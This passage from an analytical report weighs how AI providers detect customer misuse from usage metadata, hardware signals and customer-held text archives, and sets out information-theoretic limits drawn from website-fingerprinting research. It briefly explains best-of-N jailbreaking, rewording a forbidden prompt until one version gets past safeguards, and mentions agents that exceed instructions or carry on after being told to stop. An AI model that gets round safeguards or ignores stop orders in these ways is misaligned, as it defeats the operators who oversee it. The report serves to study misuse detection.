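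The facility meter is the easiest of these to install, but its results are the least certain because none of the data came from a real datacentre. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that it detects a regular cycle rather than training itself. Large batches of serving work can have one too, so a much bigger version of the translation firm's overnight job might be mistaken for training.

These scores don't show whether an operator could tell fine-tuning from training a model from scratch. All the training that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded started from existing models, and Rahman and Tajdari put both kinds in the same class. The number of chips and the length of the job would probably separate the largest runs from ordinary fine-tuning, but training a small model from scratch could look much like fine-tuning.

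There is less evidence about what kind of model a customer is serving. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system, WAVE, that identified families of serving workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy. However, its detailed counters added 12 to 53 times the original running time, which paying customers would be unlikely to accept.

### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing uses hardware to stop a cloud operator from reading or altering the jobs that customers run on its machines. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), encryption on recent Nvidia systems protects the prompts, answers and model weights in the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between chips.

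The operator still has to allocate memory, schedule the work and supply the power. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's confidential computing technology, notes that the operator can observe the timing of operations and that the design doesn't eliminate such leaks. A probe that measures electric current from outside the machine should therefore work much as before. The built-in counters may be harder to use because, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains, the customer's protected machine controls the GPU's settings.

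The operator also carries the customer's encrypted traffic. If the customer streams answers to its users without padding, the operator could record the packets and try an attack such as Whisper Leak. Some leaks reveal more than the workload's purpose. *OTRO* (2026) shows that a tokenizer's memory access pattern can expose the prompt itself, even inside a protected machine. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), researchers have not yet systematically studied several similar leaks from language models.

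Confidential computing might also let an operator learn more, if the customer agrees. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that customers could use it to prove particular facts about a job without revealing their code or data. For example, a customer might prove that it ran a certain safety test, which the operator could not learn from power readings.

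### Private Cloud Compute and the missing account

Confidential computing doesn't hide who the customer is, because the cloud operator has to bill someone for the machine. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, to hide the individual user as well. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts each request so that only certain approved servers can open it. The computers that direct traffic receive only the information needed to choose the right model, and none of it identifies the person or the device.

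Two other measures make it difficult to link a request to a person. An outside company relays the request, which hides the user's IP address from Apple. Each request also carries a single-use credential made with a blind signature. The signer approves the credential without seeing its final form, so Apple can later check that it is valid but can't tell whose it is. The servers keep no general-purpose logs and can send out only measurements that Apple specified in advance.

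If this works as Apple describes, Apple can't tell that two requests came from the same person, which removes most of the information earlier sections relied on. Without an account history, Apple can't see a user's daily rhythm, join their calls into a call graph or notice that their habits have changed. It can still count the requests each model receives. Someone who controlled both the relay and Apple's traffic-directing computers could try to match requests to addresses by their timing, but controlling only one wouldn't provide enough information.

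In 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's datacentres and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to prevent side-channel attacks, and that the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview. Google can presumably measure these machines' power use and total traffic, which would show how busy the service is but not what any one user is doing.

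Apple's approach would be harder to apply to business customers. A provider could sell them single-use credentials in advance, but it would still know how many each company had bought. It could also no longer detect stolen keys or coordinated accounts from their traffic.

### From the type of job to its purpose

Suppose two customers each fine-tune the same open-weight model on eight GPUs for six hours, one with discharge letters and the other with phishing emails of the same lengths. The chips do the same calculations on different numbers, so the operator would see almost the same power, memory and network traffic from both. A sensitive enough probe might detect slight differences, but nobody has shown that these reveal the subject of the text.

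Hardware signals are therefore good evidence of only one of the four levels of purpose, form, which is whether a customer is training a model, serving one or doing something unrelated to AI. They give some evidence of the task when the architecture is specialised, and of the field in rare cases such as the molecular models, but they don't distinguish the hospital's supplier from the phisher.

A regulator can sometimes avoid this problem by writing the rule about a workload's form, such as its size, rather than its purpose. If a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, an inspector needs to know only that such a run took place, not what the model was for. The same measurements would not help enforce a ban on training models to write phishing emails.

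## Monitoring systems that keep content out of the provider's hands

A provider usually has to read some text to tell a phisher from a hospital's supplier. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system in which software reads customers' prompts and the model's answers, and compares them across requests, without storing the text where the company's own employees can see it. Both companies already had detailed usage records, and evidently decided that these weren't enough to protect their most capable models.

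### From the 30-day rule to customer-held storage

Anthropic acted first, with a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026 for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and outputs for these models are kept for 30 days on every platform that sells them. Customers with zero data retention (a promise not to store text after processing it) had to turn retention on before using the models. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If the safety software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. The text is deleted after 30 days unless the software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

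Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to the education company DeepLearning.AI in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt one too.

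OpenAI took the opposite position on 19 August, when it promised eligible business customers zero data retention for its most capable models and previewed Private Safety Processing, its system for finding misuse across several requests. The *Wall Street Journal* saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

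A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to soften its rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the stored text into the customer's cloud account. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. OpenAI began rolling out its own system on 22 September, and Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in November.

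### One alert in each system

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what the company hopes to catch. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in another conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might be preparation for an attack.

Suppose this person works at a bank that uses OpenAI's system. The model answers the first question, and a safety classifier scans the exchange. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's account of OpenAI's implementation guide, describes the next steps. If the classifier flags the exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it, OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires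 after 30 days, and the bank must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and the record's location, but no copy.

If the system stores the second conversation too, OpenAI's software can compare the two and raise an alert. OpenAI's employees see only the alert's category and severity, which they use to decide whether to act against the account. The bank receives the full alert and can investigate using its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can send OpenAI the text.

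Storing only some exchanges may leave a gap. Houze's example is hard to detect because neither conversation looks suspicious, so the classifier might refer neither. A random sample of 5% of exchanges (an invented figure) would then include both conversations only once in 400 cases. OpenAI could narrow the gap by referring anything related to computer security, or by sampling whole accounts instead of single exchanges.

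Anthropic's system appears to avoid this problem by storing more. The bank keeps its prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, and automated systems look for patterns across them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). If they find one, they create a "Safety Case", a report without any prompts or responses, which the bank's security team can collect and investigate. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies of the conversations after the transfer. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the monitoring, and the data never leave its environment.

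| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | all prompts and outputs | exchanges that a classifier refers or a policy samples | prompts and outputs |
| Location | Anthropic or the cloud company | customer's cloud storage | customer's cloud storage |
| Customer's own encryption keys | optional for eligible customers | supported | optional |
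| Software that reads the text | Anthropic's safety systems | OpenAI's safety systems | safety systems that Anthropic or the cloud company runs |
| What the company's staff can see | flagged text, through approved reviewers | category and severity of an alert | no conversation text |

Reports differ on how long customers must keep the text under Anthropic's new system. DeepLearning.AI reported that the 30-day requirement would remain, while The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies.

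The two systems also differ in who hears about a problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that flags go directly to the customer, but not whether Anthropic's staff also learn the type of misuse. Alerting the customer works well if the culprit is a thief with the bank's password or an agent that has exceeded its instructions, but badly if it is the customer. If the invented translation firm from the first section were a front for blackmailers, the alert would go to the blackmailers. The approval process for these arrangements should keep out many such customers, though a convincing front company might still pass.

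### What customer-held keys prevent

A provider can still read text when the customer holds the encryption key. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains why, though it covers the company's key management in general rather than Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps a master key in its own cloud. OpenAI encrypts the data with a second key, which is itself encrypted with the master key. To use the data, OpenAI's software requests that the customer's key service unlock the second key, then decrypts the text.

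If the safety systems work in a similar way, a customer can refuse these requests, and anyone who steals the stored files without the key can't read them. But the monitoring works only if the customer approves them, and the software then has the plain text. DeepLearning.AI points out that a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't rule out access by the company's systems.

Like the safety verdicts in the first section, an alert such as "cyberattack, high severity" contains no customer text, but software has to read that text to produce it. Usage metadata probably has a supporting role in both systems. For instance, OpenAI's index presumably helps the software find stored records from the same account or period so that it can read them together.

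OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw these protections. After giving a customer written notice, it can make particular models ineligible for zero data retention and keep the customer's text, encrypted, on infrastructure it manages. Under this arrangement, called Private Retention, employees can't review the text unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can use a stricter arrangement, Safety Retention, which lets employees read text that its classifiers flag. OpenAI therefore seems to think that an alert's category and severity are usually enough, but that someone may have to read the text in the worst cases.

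### The case for comparing text across requests

Both companies argue that an attacker can divide a harmful project into steps that look harmless. A classifier that sees one step at a time can't distinguish that step from legitimate work. If the provider discards each step after checking it, no later check can put the steps together. Anthropic concludes that detection requires storing data long enough to compare steps over time and across accounts.

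This is a good argument for remembering *something* about each request. It doesn't establish that the provider must remember the text. It could instead keep usage metadata, or labels that software assigned while reading the text. How well these would do depends on the type of misuse:

| Example from the companies | What usage metadata might show | What the text would add |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of variations of one forbidden prompt | many requests of similar length in a short time | whether the customer is attacking the model or filling in a template |
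| Houze's two conversations | two ordinary chats | almost everything that makes them suspicious |
| An operation against about 50 organisations, in which one agent gave attack tasks to others | long chains of calls from several agents | what the agents were doing to their targets |
| Stolen customer credentials | unfamiliar hours, networks or request sizes | what the thief wants |
| An agent that carries on after being told to stop | more calls after a short message | that the message was an order to stop |

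The companies' case is weak for the first example, which Anthropic calls best-of-N jailbreaking. An attacker rewords a forbidden request until one version gets past the model's safeguards. If each version has a chance q of working, the chance that at least one of n versions works is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each version has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 500 versions has a 92% chance that at least one works, but on average more than 497 of them fail. A provider that checks each request and keeps only the verdict, as Anthropic does under its older zero-retention arrangement, could count the failures. Even if its classifier recognised only half of the attempts, the account would collect about 250 warnings. The provider could notice this without storing any text, although the text would help it find out which version worked.

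Stolen credentials are another weak example. Anthropic argues correctly that they are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, but that monitoring may need only the traffic's timing, origin and token counts, as in the theft from the translation firm.

Houze's example is much stronger. The usage metadata would connect a question about a software flaw with a question about remote access only through their shared account, which thousands of unrelated questions also share. Even here, the provider could store a few labels for each conversation, such as "software vulnerability" and "avoiding detection", and look for dangerous combinations. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly argues that a system can't detect behaviour over time without remembering something, but that security teams have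 worked with derived indicators for a generation.

Labels have disadvantages too. Someone has to choose them in advance, so an investigator who learns of a new attack in the third week can't search the first week's labels for it. Labels that fit an attacker would also fit an employee the bank pays to test its defences. The full text gives an investigator a better chance of recognising that employee and closing the case.

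A company could help settle how much of this storage is necessary by running three detectors on a large set of accounts that investigators had already judged harmful or innocent. The first would use only usage metadata, the second would add a safety verdict for each request, and the third would compare the text of many requests. With all three set to the same false positive rate, the difference in recall between the second and third would measure the benefit of storing text. If storing text raised the share of harmful accounts caught from 75% to 78%, few banks would think the gain worth a 30-day archive. A rise from 20% to 78% would make the companies' case for storage much stronger.

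Neither company has published a comparison that includes metadata alone. Outsiders have only the companies' examples, which show that some attacks might be invisible in single requests but not how common those attacks are.

Both companies also have commercial reasons to favour their conclusions. OpenAI benefits if customers believe that a rival's retention rule is unnecessary. Anthropic's prompt archive could help it catch competitors copying its models, since some of the signs of distillation it looks for are in the wording of prompts. But Anthropic introduced the rule even though it expected to lose business as a result, which is some evidence that it believed its own argument.

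Anthropic's behaviour in September suggests the opposite. In the announcement that called separate checks on each interaction insufficient, it allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and 5.1 under zero data retention until the new system was ready. The public beta came nearly three months later. Anthropic may reasonably have judged that customers it had approved posed little risk for that long. If so, how much monitoring is "sufficient" depends on who the customer is, which a provider can know without reading any prompts.

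### Customers' objections

Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Many customers understood why Anthropic wanted to monitor its models but couldn't accept its staff reading their data. Rules restrict who may see lawyers' privileged documents, drug-safety reports and nonpublic financial information. Anthropic therefore designed the system to send alerts to the customer's own employees, who already have permission to read the material.

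Customers also objected to adding another company that stores sensitive data, because they would have to notify their own customers, change contracts and arrange new audits. Keeping the text in a cloud account they already use avoids much of that work. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data.

Eight members of a security group for large banks worked out what they would need before using the most capable models. Scott DePasquale, who leads the group, listed the main questions in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*: who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. Customer-held storage answers the first question well. What automated review can see is harder to check, because the customer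 has to trust that the software does only what the provider describes.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and confidential computing could make some of these promises easier to verify, as could remote attestation, in which a machine proves which software it is running. A bank could then confirm that the monitoring program was the version it had agreed to. Tetali also lists remaining problems, including appeals, security incidents and software updates. An update is a problem because it replaces the program the bank has checked. When DeepLearning.AI compared the two systems, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its criteria for deciding what counts as unsafe.

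The new archives may also create legal risks. In the *New York Times*' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never stored their conversations. The new systems keep a record in the customer's account for up to 30 days. DeepLearning.AI notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could order that record to be disclosed in a suit against the AI company.

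False alarms are also a problem. If OpenAI's software mistakes the bank's authorised tester for an attacker, employees who see only "cyberattack, high severity" can't correct the error. The bank can explain, but it may have to hand over the private text to be believed. Gogia thinks zero data retention shifts the work of investigating to the customer rather than removing it. A large bank has a security team for that work, but a six-person firm translating discharge letters probably doesn't.

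### Dragos's two million bait prompts

A customer usually cannot check whether a provider keeps its promise not to store text. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), the cybersecurity company Dragos reported that it tried to find out by putting trackable secrets in two million prompts. It said it discovered three breaches of AI providers, stolen prompts, and zero-retention settings that had been ignored.

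The experiment ran from July to November 2026. The bait included access keys for empty Amazon cloud accounts, passwords, unique web addresses and references to private code (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Moore's team put each secret in only one prompt, sent it to only one provider, and controlled the systems that the secrets appeared to open. If someone tried a password, the team therefore knew which prompt it had come from and which provider had received it.

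*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest intrusion dated from mid-July. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that thieves tried some of the Amazon keys within hours. Resellers had also read prompts or passed them to companies that should never have received them. Some of the leaked prompts were sent with a setting requesting zero data retention.

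OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, responded on 22 November. It removed the three providers and stopped listing 125 endpoints as eligible for zero data retention. It said its own systems had not been compromised and that it had notified every customer who might be affected.

The test can prove that a prompt leaked but not that it stayed private, because a thief might copy a prompt and ignore the password in it, or a curious employee might read one without trying the password. The number of secrets that people used is therefore a minimum for the number of prompts they read. The total of two million doesn't show how common leaks are either, because that depends on how many prompts went to each provider and how many of the secrets someone used.

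Customer-held storage would prevent only some of these leaks. It would remove the provider's 30-day archive, an obvious target. But the provider would still have to decrypt each prompt to answer it, and an intruder inside its systems could copy the text at that moment. Each customer would also have to protect its own archive.

A log containing only times and token counts would have been much less useful to these thieves because it would have contained no passwords, which is an advantage of monitoring metadata alone. But Moore's method of planting a password and waiting for someone to use it wouldn't work on such a log, so a customer would have no comparable way to discover that a provider had leaked its usage records.

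## Calculating the limit of inference from metadata

A log of times and token counts can reveal only a limited amount about a customer, however good the software used to analyze it. Information theory provides ways to calculate this limit, but they require knowing how often each kind of customer produces each kind of record. Researchers have estimated these frequencies for websites but apparently not for AI companies' customers, so the customer figures in this section are invented unless a source is named.

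### Uncertainty in bits

Suppose a provider's customers build 64 types of application, all equally common, and a new customer arrives. By asking yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining types, the provider could find the right one in six questions. Its uncertainty is therefore 6 bits. For types with probabilities p, the general formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where H is the entropy. Entropy is lower when some types are more common than others. If half of all customers built support chatbots and the other 63 types shared the rest equally, it would be about 4 bits.

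The provider can settle some of the questions from metadata, such as whether the customer streams its answers, sends more than 10,000 tokens per request or stops at weekends. If each of these facts halves the number of possible types, eight types remain, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Writing Y for the type and X for the metadata, this remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). The reduction is the mutual information:

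I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 6 − 3 = 3 bits

In practice, clues usually overlap. For example, overnight batch jobs rarely stream responses, so a provider that already knows a customer runs such jobs learns little from the absence of streaming.

### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality turns the remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For K types,

error ≥ (H(Y|X) − 1) / log₂ K

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the reasoning. Given the classifier's guess, learning whether it is right provides at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens only as often as the classifier makes a mistake, finding the true type takes at most another log₂ K bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + error × log₂ K, and rearranging gives the inequality.

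The inequality holds for every classifier because a guess computed from metadata can't contain more information about the type than the metadata do. This rule is called the data processing inequality.

In the example, the minimum error is (3 − 1)/6, or one third. This formula rounds some terms, and the exact version gives 34.6%. Improving the software can't lower this minimum, though better records might.

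The result is a floor, not a prediction, because 3 bits of information can be more or less useful for guessing:

| What the metadata reveal | Accuracy of the best possible classifier |
|---|---|
| Which of eight groups of eight types the customer belongs to | 12.5% |
| The exact type for half of customers, and nothing about the rest | 50.8% |
| One type that is 65.4% likely for each customer, with the other 63 equally likely | 65.4% |

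The top row is the worst case. *Inevitability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage in the Multi-Class Setting* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) shows that the best classifier's accuracy is always at least 2ᴵ/K, where I is the mutual information. That bound is 8/64 here. A real classifier can do worse if it has too little training data. The middle row might be the most useful to a provider, because the provider would know which half of its customers it had identified.

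### Permitted or harmful

The simple form of Fano's inequality is useless for two classes, such as permitted and harmful, because the uncertainty is at most 1 bit and the formula subtracts 1. A better measure is the total variation distance, d, between the two classes' metadata. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of records, between the share of harmful customers whose records fall in the set and the share of permitted customers whose records do. The distance is 0 if the two classes produce every record equally often, and 1 if their records never overlap.

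A classifier chooses a set of records to flag. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harmful customers and its accuracy on permitted ones, is

(recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

Recall minus the false positive rate can't exceed d, so the best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + d)/2. This is 60% when d is 0.2 and falls to 50%, the same as tossing a coin, when d is 0.

Metadata can be useful even when d is small. Suppose 1 customer in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier that flags 30% of harmful customers and 10% of permitted ones has a balanced accuracy of 60%, but only about 1 in 3,300 of the customers it flags is harmful. A second classifier that flags 20% of harmful customers and no permitted ones has the same balanced accuracy, but every customer it flags is harmful. A provider would much prefer the second classifier. It is possible only if some harmful customers leave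 records that permitted customers never leave.

### When more requests help

A small difference between two classes becomes easier to detect over many requests. Suppose that answers are longer than questions in 60% of one class's requests and 40% of the other's, and that requests are independent. A classifier can then count which kind of request is more common:

| Requests observed | Best balanced accuracy, 60% against 40% | Best balanced accuracy, same distribution |
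|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 11 | 75% | 50% |
| 25 | 85% | 50% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% |

According to Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, the error falls exponentially as observations accumulate, provided the distributions differ. Observing more requests does not reduce the error if the distributions are the same.

Two customers' metadata counts as the same only if it is the same over their whole histories. Two customers might send equal numbers of short and long requests, one alternating between them and the other sending them in random order. An observer could tell these customers apart from a sequence of requests but not from a single one.

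The table also overstates accuracy for real customers, because their requests aren't independent. If each customer gets either only long answers or only short ones, a single request reveals everything that length can reveal, and accuracy stays at 60% however many more arrive. When a customer sends the same template a million times, the provider learns a lot about that customer but little about what its class has in common. To learn that, the provider needs data from more customers.

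### Bayes error on real traffic

Calculating d or H(Y|X) exactly requires knowing how often each class produces each possible record. Researchers have instead tried to estimate such limits from samples of Tor traffic.

In *Bayes, not Naïve*, Cherubin (2017) estimated the Bayes error, the error of an ideal classifier that knows all these frequencies. If one page usually takes four seconds to load and another six, but either can take five, even the ideal classifier will sometimes be wrong about a five-second visit.

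Cherubin started with a simple classifier that gives each new recording the label of the most similar one in its training data. With unlimited data, its error is at most twice the Bayes error, so its mistakes indicate how well any classifier could do. The exact formula for K pages is

Bayes error ≥ (1 − 1/K) × (1 − √(1 − e/(1 − 1/K)))

where e is the simple classifier's error. With 100 pages and an error of 12%, the floor is 6.2%, which is what Cherubin reported for ordinary Tor traffic. The data consisted of 90 visits to each page.

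He also estimated floors for defences that disguise traffic. WTF-PAD adds dummy packets, while CS-BuFLO and Tamaraw send packets at a nearly constant rate. Veicht, Renggli and Barradas (2022), in *DeepSE-WF*, later tested six attacks on different recordings, with 4,500 visits to each of 100 sites:

| Defence | Cherubin's floor | Lowest error in the tests by Veicht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 0.7% |
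| WTF-PAD | 48.6% | 3.3% |
| CS-BuFLO | 61.9% | 80.9% |
| Tamaraw | 69.0% | 93.2% |

The attacks went far below two of the floors. This comparison isn't strictly fair because the datasets differ, but Veicht and colleagues also ran Cherubin's method on their own recordings, using 90 visits per site. One attack again beat the supposed minimum error against every defence except the constant-rate ones.

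Cherubin had acknowledged the two weaknesses behind this. His floors applied only to statistics that researchers had chosen by hand, and neural networks can find patterns those statistics leave out. The floors were also guaranteed only for unlimited data. He had tried using complete recordings instead, but the estimates converged too slowly to be useful.

Veicht and colleagues replaced the hand-picked statistics with ones learned by neural networks. This lowered the estimates of the minimum error, but their method can still overestimate it. In a test on mixed traffic from several sites, for which they knew the true minimum, their estimate was higher.

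An estimate of the lowest possible error rate is weak evidence that nobody can infer something from metadata, because a better classifier may have a lower one. A classifier that is wrong 20% of the time in a fair test is stronger evidence that the inference is possible, because the lowest possible error rate for that task is then about 20% or less.

### Leakage in bits

Li, Guo and Hopper (2017), in *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses*, estimated mutual information directly. They fitted smooth curves to show how often each website produced each value of 3,043 traffic statistics. With 100 equally likely sites, there were 6.64 bits to learn:

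| Information used | Bits revealed |
|---|---|
| Total loading time | 1.21 |
| Number of outgoing packets, rounded (the best single statistic) | 3.45 |
| 13 packet counts together | 5.75 |
| The most informative groups of statistics | 6.63 |

Of these, packet counts are the most like a provider's token counts, and they revealed most of what could be learned. Token counts probably reveal much less about customers' applications, because two customers with the same type of application may send documents of quite different lengths, whereas a web page sends roughly the same files to every visitor.

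In an open-world test, the total fell to between 1.62 and 1.82 bits. Most visits were probably to unmonitored sites, so there was less uncertainty to begin with. The lower total doesn't mean the traffic was less distinctive.

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of how much information leaks. A classifier that always narrows 100 sites down to two candidates, including the correct one, but then picks the wrong one has zero accuracy, even though it has correctly ruled out 98 sites. They calculate that a classifier with 5% accuracy on 100 sites could reveal anywhere from 0.06 to 6.36 bits of information.

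One of their results suggests that measuring leakage in bits can mislead too. For one version of BuFLO, another constant-rate defence, they measured 4.56 bits of leakage across 94 sites, but their classifier was only 7.4% accurate. If that measurement is right, some classifier could reach at least 25% according to the formula from Liu and colleagues. Either their classifier was poor or the measurement was too high.

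There is evidence for both explanations. Li and colleagues measured 6.4 bits for WTF-PAD when the best published attack on it was only 26% accurate. Deep Fingerprinting soon reached 90%, which strongly supported their method. But Veicht and colleagues found that the same method gave nearly the maximum for every defence they tried. For CS-BuFLO, this would mean that an almost perfect attack exists, though the best of their six attacks was wrong 81% of the time. Their own estimate for CS-BuFLO was 2.46 bits.

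Other researchers who used the method also had mixed results. In *Mockingbird* (2019), the leakage was largely consistent with the accuracy of attacks. In *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021), statistics learned by a neural network leaked more than the hand-picked ones. A perfect replacement is unlikely because no estimator can converge faster than all others for every kind of data, as *F-BLEAU* (2019) explains.

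Nobody appears to have published such estimates for an AI provider's business customers. Chen's test on medical chat users allows a rough calculation for one clue, message length. Using length alone, Chen's method had a 0.54 chance of ranking a random medical user above a random non-medical one. If the method used length as well as possible, d was at most 2 × 0.54 − 1, or 0.08, and no classifier using only length could have a balanced accuracy above 54%.

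### The identical-traffic argument

Some harmful projects may be impossible to recognise from metadata because a permitted project could produce the same traffic. The argument goes back to an idealised attacker in website fingerprinting, described by Cherubin, who has a complete table of the traffic that every page can produce and makes mistakes only when several pages produce identical traffic. A provider with an equally complete table of the metadata its customers' projects can produce still could not distinguish an honest translation firm from a blackmailer's front if both produced the same metadata.

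The argument assumes that a classifier must treat identical records alike, that permitted projects can match harmful ones, and that such matches are common. The first premise is certain because the records are the classifier's only input. However, records that match in one respect may differ in another. Walkie-Talkie, a defence for Tor, makes pairs of websites produce the same sequence of incoming and outgoing packets. An attack that uses only the sequence can't be more than 50% accurate at telling the two sites apart, and Deep Fingerprinting reached 49.7%. The attack in *Tik-Tok* (2019) also used packet timing, which Walkie-Talkie doesn't disguise, and reached up to 97%. A provider that can't separate two customers by token counts should therefore check their timing, payment records and tool calls before concluding they are indistinguishable.

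Some permitted projects require the same work from the model as harmful ones. For example, someone training a bank's staff can request the same phishing emails as a thief. The model would do the same work for both, so there is no obvious reason for the token counts to differ.

This limit is consistent with Liu and colleagues' proof that efficient encrypted systems inevitably leak some information about what people are doing. Their theorem assumes that the activities already differ measurably before encryption, so it doesn't apply to two customers doing the same thing for different reasons.

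The weakest premise is that such matches are common. In the tests on harmful agents, several classifiers missed most of the harmful runs, but Deep Fingerprinting found 17 of the 20. At least some of those runs must therefore have differed from the harmless ones, though perhaps only because they came from different collections of tasks.

Metadata can help a provider find harmful customers even when some permitted customers produce the same patterns. If a pattern is 50 times as common among harmful customers as among permitted ones, most customers who show it may still be permitted, but the provider can use it to decide which customers to investigate first. Metadata reveal nothing about intent only if harmful and permitted customers produce every pattern at the same rate.

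### Scale, persistence and refusals

People who think metadata can reveal intent might argue that harmful projects differ from permitted ones in scale, persistence or how often the model refuses requests.

Scale is a good clue when the harm requires a lot of output, as copying a model does. But with one harmful customer for every 10,000 permitted ones, only about 1 in 101 of the customers sending more than 100,000 requests a week would be harmful, even if every harmful customer and just 1% of permitted customers sent that many. An offender can also spread the work over many accounts, although coordinated activity may reveal that the accounts are linked. Scale doesn't help identify someone who needs only a few answers, like the person in OpenAI's example who asks about a software flaw and later about remote access.

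Persistence could mean continuing for months or trying again after a failure. A long history helps the provider only if the project's traffic differs from permitted traffic. Repeated attempts are more informative, but a developer fixing a prompt that keeps producing the wrong format can leave much the same records as an attacker rewording a forbidden one. The provider could tell them apart more easily if it knew why each attempt had failed.

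Refusals could be the best clue of the three. Suppose the model refuses 5% of a harmful customer's requests and 0.5% of a permitted customer's, and the provider flags anyone with at least five refusals in 200 requests. If refusals are independent, the provider would catch 97% of harmful customers and wrongly flag about 0.35% of permitted ones. If 1 in 10,000 customers is harmful, about 1 flag in 37 would be correct.

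Security testers, crime novelists and AI safety researchers may also get many refusals. If 1% of permitted customers have the same 5% refusal rate, only 1 flag in 137 is correct. The provider can't separate these customers from harmful ones by waiting for more refusals. A careful offender who words every request innocently may get hardly any refusals. The blackmailer's translation firm would probably get none, since translating a discharge letter is an ordinary request.

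### Whether a refusal count is metadata

Like the safety verdicts discussed earlier, a refusal count contains none of the customer's words but depends on them. The same is true of some error counts:

| Event | What a log might hold | Does it depend on what the text means? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key, too many requests or a server failure | Error code | No |
| Input too long | Error code and token count | No, only on its length |
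| Safety software blocks a request | Error code or reason for stopping | Yes |
| The model declines in its answer | A normal completed response, unless software labels it a refusal | Yes |

A refusal reflects a judgement about what the customer asked for, whereas a token count mainly reflects the text's length, even though a tokenizer also has to process the text to produce it.

A customer might reasonably object less to a count of the model's own refusals than to a separate safety scan, because the model has to process the prompt anyway to answer it. But if the model declines in ordinary prose, a person or a program must read the answer to count it as a refusal.

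A provider could try to guess refusals from output length alone. If the translation firm usually gets 1,000 tokens back for a 900-token letter, a 60-token answer stands out and might be a refusal, though the letter might also have been mostly blank. The guess would be much less reliable for a support chatbot whose answers are often that short. Because this method uses only metadata, the data processing inequality implies that the guessed refusals add no information about the customer beyond what the lengths and other records already contain.

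Actual refusals can add information because they depend on the text itself, so a provider testing how well it could detect misuse from usage metadata alone should leave them out.
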